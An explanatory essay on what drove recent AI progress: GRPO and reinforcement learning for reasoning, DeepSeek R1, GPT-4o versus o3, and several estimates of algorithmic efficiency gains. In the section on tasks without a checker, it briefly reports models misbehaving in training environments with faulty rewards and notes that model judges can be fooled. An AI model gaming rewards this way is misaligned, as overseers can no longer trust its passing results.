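Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The weights are:

Correct answers: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

Wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The two positive weights and the six negative ones add up to zero. If only one answer had been correct, its weight would have been +2.65 and that of each wrong answer −0.38, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight had been correct, or all eight wrong, there would be no difference to learn from. Training therefore works only on problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

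Every token in an answer gets that answer's weight. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training adjusts the parameters to raise this quantity, averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the eight answers:

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − βD

The clip function keeps ρ within a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in a correct answer had a probability of 0.50, raising it to 0.60 makes ρ equal to 1.2, and the first term becomes 1.2 × 1.73, or 2.08. Raising the probability further does not increase this term. For a token in a wrong answer that also started at 0.50, the benefit of lowering the probability stops at 0.40. Clipping prevents eight attempts at one question from changing the model too much. D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and it serves the same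 purpose as the penalty in InstructGPT's training. The model then writes new answers with its updated parameters, and the process repeats.

The method gives every step in an answer the same credit. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one bad one, training discourages all ten. These errors tend to average out over many attempts because good steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. Proximal policy optimization, the older algorithm that InstructGPT used, trains another network to estimate how well an answer is going at each token. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory because the extra network can be as large as the model itself.

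### Four models from one DeepSeek base

DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, is the clearest public case, because it has the same network as DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek published how it trained both. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to V3's base model, without first training it to imitate example answers. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When it attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7%.

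People had discussed these problems online, so V3's pretraining text could have included them. But the base model had seen the same text and still scored 15.6%, so memorized answers alone can't explain the rise. R1-Zero's responses also grew much longer during training, and it began to recheck its own steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To train R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples of reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning. It next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected responses and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also used reward models for general helpfulness. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary V3 assistant. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, R1 scored 90.8% and V3 scored 88.5%.

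DeepSeek later reported that R1's post-training took about 147,000 GPU hours, adding less than 6% to the 2.66 million used to pretrain V3.

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a broader comparison. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so it can place models on one scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. DeepSeek released four models in five months on the base model it had finished in December 2024, and Epoch AI gives them these scores:

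| Model | Release | Reasons at length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | No | 137.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | Yes | 142.0 |

R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, which came out less than a month earlier. The updated V3 gained 4 points through better post-training alone, and it answers directly, so the benefit doesn't come entirely from letting the model write more. The gap was similar for Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, when the version that reasons at length scored 144.8 and the one that answers directly scored 139.0. Google's first attempt, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 136.2, only a point above the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, and that difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

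### GPT-4o and o3

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 has become the standard example for closed models, usually with index scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026) quotes the two scores in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* without naming the index. The scores come from Kaplan's December 2026 post, which set OpenAI's published pretraining losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart, gives the values from Kaplan's charts. They differ slightly from Epoch AI's public scores.

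| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on one index and 18 points higher on the other, although their losses differ by only 0.002. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so that difference equals about a month of that decline. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, was more than a year ahead of o3 in loss but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. The pattern is the same for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text (not comparable with OpenAI's losses), while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

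In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 the one exception. His evidence is that GPT-5.2's pretraining loss was hardly better than that of GPT-4, almost three years earlier.

That conclusion depends on a narrow measurement. OpenAI calculated the losses on a small sample of its own code, and it changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons between those two. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 avoids the tokenizer problem, but two models that predict OpenAI's code equally well could still differ in how well they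 predict mathematics. Equal loss also does not prove that the two share a base model. OpenAI keeps secret which models share one, and AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* offers only a best guess.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't account for all of o3's gain over GPT-4o. AI Futures Project describes OpenAI's reasoning training as some mixture of reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data, and o3 uses far more computation per answer than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is a weak comparison too. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests that OpenAI had probably not applied reinforcement learning to it very effectively, because this is inconvenient with such a large model. The comparison is good evidence that post-training added much more than pretraining at OpenAI in those years, but poor evidence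 that a better base model would have added little with the same post-training.

### When progress sped up

If reinforcement learning made the difference, progress should have sped up when laboratories adopted it. It did, though estimates of the date vary. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in April 2024, when the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The length of software task that a model can complete, as measured by the research organization METR, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

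The fitted trend dates the start of the acceleration to April 2024, five months before its supposed cause, o1-preview, but a few dozen noisy scores can't fix a date that precisely. Comparing types of model is more informative. Since September 2024, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year with reasoning models included and by 6 without them.

In November 2026, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist examined the laboratories separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and attributed the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI. Its models began improving about twice as fast and pulled ahead of everyone else's, so the industry's trend nearly matched OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but they began improving about twice as fast in late 2025 and then caught up. Each company therefore accelerated once. If the whole field had accelerated by that much twice, the frontier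 would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it is not.

Many people attribute the later acceleration to AI coding agents that speed up Anthropic's research. nostalgebraist was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Nobody proposed coding agents as the cause of the similar change in 2024, because they weren't good enough then. nostalgebraist asks why both changes shouldn't have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic began using about a year later.

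Epoch AI's scores fit the claim about timing. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, about 13 points a year, and then to 162.5 by June 2026, about 22 a year. It is less certain that reinforcement learning explains the faster gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor, so the later change would have to come from doing more reinforcement learning, not from starting it. Anthropic's pretraining also improved over the same period, from a loss of 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.250 by April 2026, and a better base model could account for some of the gain. Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.

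A more basic doubt is whether the index can show an acceleration at all. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about the vertical axes of such charts, compares the index to IQ, where a step from 100 to 115 need not be the same amount of intelligence as one from 115 to 130. The essay also suggests that the index and METR's measure may share a flaw that produced the 2024 acceleration in both. This is a fair warning about slopes, but it doesn't affect direct comparisons such as R1-Zero's improvement from 5 problems to 21.

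Some people agree that progress has accelerated but think others exaggerate by how much. The LessWrong post *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up* says progress in 2025 was somewhat above the earlier trend, and counts only deep learning at scale, and perhaps generative pretraining, as breakthroughs.

### How much computation it takes

R1's reinforcement learning used little compute, but laboratories soon used more. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports a roughly tenfold increase in training compute and finds that more compute improves results in reinforcement learning, as it did in pretraining. In July 2025, xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as running "at pretraining scale", which implies that the two stages used similar amounts of compute.

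For 2026, leading laboratories have disclosed little about how they divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. According to Machine Heart, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that most Claude models released during the year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. That figure is an upper limit on the total and isn't broken down by stage. Kaplan adds that the company needs a great deal of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Even with full disclosure, reinforcement learning's share would depend on the unit of measurement. Generating attempts token by token leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle while it reads the cache, so reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of chip hours than of FLOP. It is also unclear which stage should include the computation used when one model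 writes text to train the next.

Spending on reinforcement learning can't keep growing at its early rate for long. Ten times as much reinforcement learning as R1 had would have raised the combined cost of V3 and R1 by about half. Another tenfold increase would have multiplied that new total by more than four. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* judged that extra computation probably brought larger gains in reasoning training than in pretraining, but a stage that starts small and has had little attention is likely to show high returns at first. Grok 4 scored 7.8 points more than Grok 3, not much more than the gain from V3 to R1, although reinforcement learning took a far larger share of Grok 4's computation. The models differ in other ways, and points may be harder to gain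 at higher scores, so this is only a hint that returns are falling.

### Whether it adds abilities or draws them out

Pachocki thinks most other techniques only harness what pretraining produced. If the same is true of reinforcement learning, the base model can already solve the problems, and the further training only makes it do so reliably. GRPO is some evidence for this, since it can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally.

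In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They let each model attempt each problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the trained models solved far more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up with and then overtook them. Training had concentrated the models on solutions they could already find, and seemed to have reduced the variety of their solutions.

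Another 2025 study, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with rewards assigned at random. The model's score on a set of 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from something already in the model. Models from the Llama and OLMo families did not improve in this way, so the result may have more to do with Qwen's pretraining than with reinforcement learning in general. Results from Qwen models alone are therefore weak evidence that a training method works.

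The main reply is that reliability is itself an ability. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count it as able to solve the problem. But a user without an answer key couldn't tell which attempt was right. Reliability matters more on longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 100-step job without an error 0.6% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time does so 61% of the time.

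Nvidia researchers also dispute the finding itself. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. It beat its starting model however many attempts each was allowed, and solved some problems that the starting model never solved. The starting model had already learned to reason from R1's answers, so this didn't test a raw base model, but it suggests that the ceiling in the earlier study came partly from short training on narrow tasks.

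Neither side has shown how this works in the largest models, where reinforcement learning runs longest. The elicitation view is probably right about the source of the first gains, since R1-Zero improved so much with so little computation. But a long run can also build on its own gains. Once a model reliably solves problems it used to solve one time in 50, it begins to solve harder ones occasionally and can learn from those.

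### One grade for thousands of tokens

Reinforcement learning also learns slowly for the computation it uses. In pretraining, a model learns from every token of text. In RLVR, it may write 10,000 tokens and get a single grade of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information, or 0.81 bits on average if a quarter of attempts succeed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning offers a model only between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining.

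The calculation is correct, but some bits are more useful than others. Most of what a model learns from another trillion tokens of web pages has little bearing on whether it can fix a bug, while the mark on an attempted fix measures that directly. R1-Zero's AIME accuracy more than quadrupled during training that used a few per cent of the computation pretraining had taken, which couldn't have happened if bits of information were the right measure of progress.

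Developers can also recover some of the lost efficiency. Once a model has found a correct solution, another model can learn from every token of its text, so the compute-intensive search happens only once. DeepSeek did this when it fine-tuned R1 on selected responses, and again when it trained small Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning. The argument does show that reinforcement learning can't replace pretraining as a source of broad knowledge. Marking answers right or wrong can teach a model to use a theorem well, but it is an extremely slow way to teach the model that the theorem exists.

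### Tasks without a checker

Programs can't check most work, and progress on tasks that are hard to verify may not have sped up. R1 doubled V3's score on competition mathematics but gained only 2.3 points on MMLU, where V3 was already close to the top and much of the test is recall. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures (the index, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics benchmarks). But the index is biased toward tasks that RLVR can train on, because benchmarks usually need answers that can be scored automatically.

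Evidence from actual work supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that forecasters infer from index scores with records from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the inferred lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap between benchmarks and research work doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails to transfer. Real projects are also harder because they involve unwritten context and unclear goals, and a model without reinforcement learning might have done worse.

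One reply is that developers can make more tasks checkable. They can break a research report into a list of requirements and have another model mark each one, or give an agent a simulated office and check whether the right file ends up in the right place. This extends the method but brings back InstructGPT's problem, since a model acting as judge can be fooled. Programs that check results have gaps too. Anthropic has thousands of these training environments, and according to Machine Heart, Kaplan's post links some recent misbehaviour by the company's models to environments with faulty rewards.

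The other reply is that a large part of the economy consists of work whose results can be checked. Software can be checked with tests, and a model that learns to plan, notice errors and recover from them while programming may use the same habits in other work. How far those habits carry over is still disputed, and the laboratories best placed to measure it publish index scores instead.

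## How much each kind of change contributed

Reinforcement learning raised scores in mathematics competitions, the Muon optimizer saved computation, and the Chinchilla rule lowered loss. To compare such different gains, researchers ask how much extra computation the old method would have needed to achieve the same effect.

### A common unit

If an old recipe takes 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one takes 5 × 10²¹, the new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Muon needed 52% of AdamW's computation in Moonshot's tests, a gain of 1.9. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and very occasionally about 10.

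The gain can depend on the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat it as a function f of the computing budget C, such that the new recipe with C/f(C) matches the old one with C. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts has a gain of 1.1 over a dense model in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a gain of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A single figure for a scale-dependent improvement like this means little without the computing budget.

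Gains from separate changes multiply, so researchers divide the credit by counting doublings. If one change gives an 8-fold gain and another a 2-fold gain, the total is 16-fold, or four doublings. The first change accounts for three of them, so it gets three-quarters of the credit. This method fails when the old recipe could never match the new one's result, however long it ran.

### An estimate from 231 published models

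Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results that researchers had published between 2012 and 2023 for language models on three standard test texts. For 231 models they had the loss, the date, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They took the Chinchilla formula for loss and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years went by:

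Effective N = N × e^(aY)

Effective D = D × e^(bY)

Y is the number of years since a fixed date, and a and b are constants estimated by the fit. If a later model has a lower loss than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the formula counts the difference as the effect of better methods.

By this estimate, the computation needed for a given loss halved about every 7.5 months. The nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 such periods, which gives the widely quoted gain of about 22,000-fold (2^14.4). Ho and colleagues call this figure a naive extrapolation, and they did not see a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, wider than the 5 to 14 months in the paper's first version. With a halving time of 22.5 months, the gain over nine years would be only about 28-fold.

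Computing budgets grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so, measured in doublings, scale accounts for 58% of the total and better methods for 42%. In a second calculation, which splits up the improvement from one model to another, scale accounts for 60% to 95%. By this calculation, more parameters and more text account for 87% of the improvement from an early transformer of 2018 to DeepMind's Gopher of 2021.

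The method assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called this clearly false in a review for Epoch AI. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the assumption could bias the result badly in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Laboratories' methods can differ widely at the same time. Magic, a developer of coding agents, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4-Pro with about one-fiftieth of the computation, a few months after DeepSeek released it.

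Ho and colleagues also can't separate better text from better algorithms, because either would let a model reach a lower loss with fewer tokens. Their smooth yearly rate doesn't show which inventions mattered. They added a separate term only for the transformer, and estimated that its gain over earlier designs was 8.4 at 10²² FLOP and 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP, or about a quarter of all the progress from better methods.

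### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency by experiment. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with its older counterpart, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
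| AdamW instead of simple gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| RoPE instead of sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Every gain in the table is below 2, and the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the gains for the changes to the network and its learning-rate schedule gives 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all of these changes at once, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted version. They found a similar shortfall when they compared the modern transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which dominated language modelling before 2017. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7.

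They attribute this to old parts doing worse in a network built around newer parts than in their original setting, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. Removing parts one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributes. But the size of the shortfall is uncertain. When they compared individual training runs instead of curves fitted to many runs, the modern transformer's lead over the old one was 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

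None of this comes near 22,000. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, tokenizers and data brings the total to about 76. But these measurements come from tiny runs, in which the models reached a loss of 5.3, or a perplexity of 200. So Gundlach and colleagues next trained each kind of network at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the transformers, and fitted a curve to the best losses:

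Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

2017-style transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^−0.089

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss floor, the E in the Chinchilla formula. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the refinements between them help by about the same factor at any size. The LSTM's exponent is smaller, so it falls further behind as runs grow.

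If the curves are extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model of 2023, the 2017-style transformer would reach a loss 0.81 above the floor. An LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1,400 times as much, to match it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 1,309, which they divide into factors of 352 for replacing the LSTM with a transformer that followed the Kaplan rule and 3.7 for correcting that rule to Chinchilla's. Including factors of 1.33 for smaller refinements and 2 for mixture of experts, their total is about 3,360. Measured in doublings, replacing the LSTM accounts for 72% of this total, and the two scale-dependent changes (this and the corrected scaling rule) together account for 88%.

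The study compares its 3,360-fold efficiency gain with the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues, and reports a remaining gap of 6.5 times. The gap is wider than that, because the study's figure covers 2012 to 2023 and Ho and colleagues' covers only 2014 to 2023. It is fairer to compare the annual rates, which are 2.1 times for the study and about 3 times for Ho and colleagues.

### How firm the 3,360 is

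The extrapolation reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run. Changing the difference between the exponents by up to 25%, with the curves fixed where Gundlach and colleagues had data, could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their paper gave 6,930. They also point out that researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than theirs.

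Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 8.4 at 10²² FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues' figure is in the hundreds. The estimates differ because the studies made different assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage at every size, which makes its gain nearly constant. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a separate slope for each design, which lets the gain grow without limit. Researchers have little reason to train an LSTM large enough to show which assumption is right, and nobody has done so.

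The ranking of the changes is more certain than the total. In every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried, replacing the LSTM and adopting the Chinchilla rule made up most of the progress they could account for. The ranking would change only if the small refinements interacted in some unexpected way at large scale. The curves show a slight hint of this, because the modern transformer's exponent is a little larger than the old one's. If that difference is real, the modern parts gain another 11% for each tenfold increase in computation, or about 70% over the extrapolation's five orders of magnitude.

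### What remains after GPT-2

The transformer replaced the LSTM in 2017, two years before GPT-2, so most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues found does not explain the difference between GPT-2 and its successors. Without the factor of 352 from that change, a gain of about 10 remains, which comes from the Chinchilla rule, mixture of experts and the small refinements. The Chinchilla rule partly corrects advice published a year after GPT-2.

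The gains from small refinements are even smaller when measured against GPT-2, because the largest gain in the table came from normalizing before each layer, which GPT-2 already did. Multiplying the separate gains from the other refinements, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE, gives 1.8. RoPE's gain was measured against fixed sinusoidal position encodings rather than the learned ones GPT-2 used, but Vaswani and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

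GPT-2 took roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and DeepSeek V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 39,000 times as much. A tenfold gain from better methods would therefore account for about a sixth of the doublings from compute and methods combined. This is close to the 13% that Ho and colleagues attributed to better methods between the 2018 transformer and Gopher. Both figures are based only on loss and exclude post-training, and Gundlach and colleagues also exclude data. They are therefore stronger evidence that the network changed little than that training methods advanced.

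The choice of baseline also affects the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with the same design, each trained with more computation than the last. Their measured efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a factor of 2 relative to a dense transformer. Because the design never changes, the yearly "algorithmic progress" over the LSTM comes entirely from larger computing budgets. The LSTM is therefore the wrong baseline for measuring what has improved since GPT-2.

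### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026 Patel and Han tested Millidge's claim that *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and differ in optimizer, initial weights and learning-rate schedule as well as in the network. The datasets range from OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's Reddit-filtered training data, to UltraFineWeb.

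They used the recipes to train models on the datasets with five computing budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and chose the best number of parameters for each budget. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by loss. At the largest budget, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and six years of better recipes a factor of 3.7.

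Measured in doublings, the gains are 3.6 and 1.9, which gives data about two-thirds of the credit, although the ratio of the raw gains is about three to one. The two gains also overlap. If they were independent, they would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or 44, but when Patel and Han compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair, they found an improvement of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to 15 over six years.

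Patel and Han nevertheless describe the effects of recipe and dataset as mostly independent, because adding an effect for each explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores across the 49 combinations. Effects can add up in benchmark points without multiplying in computation. If scores rise steeply with computation in very small runs and more slowly in larger ones, a given number of points corresponds to fewer doublings of computation in smaller runs. Two improvements together reach further into the range of small runs than either does alone, so their joint gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Patel and Han don't offer this or any other explanation, and noise could also be responsible, since they trained most of the 49 combinations only once.

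Gundlach and colleagues' 7.9 falls short of 21.7 by about the same ratio as 15 falls short of 44. Multiplying published gains is likely to overstate the combined gain, perhaps by a factor of three.

The experiment has other limits that affect its estimate of how much data and models each contributed. Its largest run used about an eighth of GPT-2's training computation. Patel and Han suspect that clean text matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, and that a very large model may do better with as much text as it can get. They tuned mainly the learning rate. Their benchmarks are largely questions in ordinary English. Models trained on the Pile, a mix of papers, code, patents and other sources, did worse on them than models trained on the older and much smaller OpenWebText, but the order might well have been different on a programming test. They also left out text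 written by models or by paid experts, so the true contribution of data could be larger than they measured.

The test's coverage of recipes has a more important gap. OLMo 2 is dense, so the test omits mixture of experts, and it doesn't measure efficiency gains in running a trained model. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They argue that its main contribution was to make large amounts of computation usable. As runs grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes too slow, and much of the research on normalization, initial weights, attention and expert layers went into removing those obstacles. A run that GPT-2's recipe can complete without trouble can't measure that contribution. If GPT-2's recipe could not train a trillion-parameter model at all, its successor's compute-equivalent gain at that size would be unbounded, whatever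 the gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Reasoning training in the same unit

All of these studies cover only pretraining. In August 2025, Ho and Arden Berg tried to put reasoning models on the same scale in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining computation to benchmark score for OpenAI's ordinary GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the computation that went into the reasoning model's presumed base model. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, they estimated that an ordinary model would need about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining computation to match o1.

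Across several benchmarks and model pairs, the results ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 100 and centred on about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computation. A factor of 10 in one step is at least as large as Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer, and about as large as all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found after the transformer combined.

Part of the gain comes from letting the model write more. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and concluded that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributed a factor of about 3. Longer thinking also makes each use of the model more expensive, because it multiplied the number of tokens Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote by 10 to 20.

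The estimate has several weak points. Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model grew out of. They fitted an S-shaped curve to only a few models, and because such a curve flattens near the top, a few extra points there translate into an enormous amount of hypothetical pretraining compute. For the highest scores, there isn't enough text to carry out that pretraining. They also counted none of the improvements in pretraining between models, which would make the true gain from reasoning larger. Benchmarks also favour the checkable tasks on which this training works best. Even so, only about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement.

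### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) instead compared models whose base versions predict text equally well. It covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss.

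The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. With loss held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. Improvements that don't show up in base-model loss therefore raised scores at 52% of the frontier's pace (95% interval, 35% to 75%). The results were similar whether Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code or other text, which is somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's published losses all come from code.

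Ivanov was mainly interested in a proposal to slow AI development by limiting how low loss may go, and 52% is a useful number for that purpose. It needs more care as a share of credit. The 6.9 points describe the average trend across 19 models, while the 13.3 describe only the record-setters, so the remaining 48% isn't simply the contribution of better pretraining. Later models also tended to have lower loss, and 19 models are not many for separating the effect of release date from that of loss. Better pretraining text can also raise scores without lowering loss, and that gain would be counted in the 52% instead of as pretraining.

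Open-weight developers can also raise scores at a fixed loss by training on the answers of stronger closed models, without discovering anything themselves. Ivanov doesn't claim that the figure applies to closed laboratories. OpenAI gained 22 index points from GPT-4o to o3 at almost the same loss, which suggests that the share was far above half for that company in that period.

### Why the answers differ

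| Study | Period | Measure | Largest runs tested | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | Published models | 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | Under 10¹⁸ FLOP, then extrapolated | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Recent years | Capability in general | Published models | 10 |
| MIRI | Recent years | Benchmark index | Published models | 60 |

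The last row comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The analysis tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach a given score. The gains of 60× a year and 1.57× a year are estimates of different quantities.

Much of the spread comes from the choice between loss and benchmarks. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the first two rows exclude post-training, while the last two include at least some of it. Training on text that resembles a benchmark also raises scores, which makes data appear to contribute more. Magic's comparison shows that loss results also depend on the kind of text tested. Its recipe needed 47 times less computation than Nemotron 3 Ultra's to predict private code equally well, but only 15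 times less for mathematics problems. Compared with DeepSeek V4-Pro's recipe, it needed 48 times less for code and 127 times less for mathematics.

Another difference is whose computation counts. When a small model trains on a large one's answers, researchers normally count only the small model's own run. Ho's review for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT with 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train BERT. Estimates based on the model that reaches a given level with the least training computation include all such cases. They describe how quickly others can catch up with a result, which is important, but they overstate how much more a leading laboratory gets from each FLOP.

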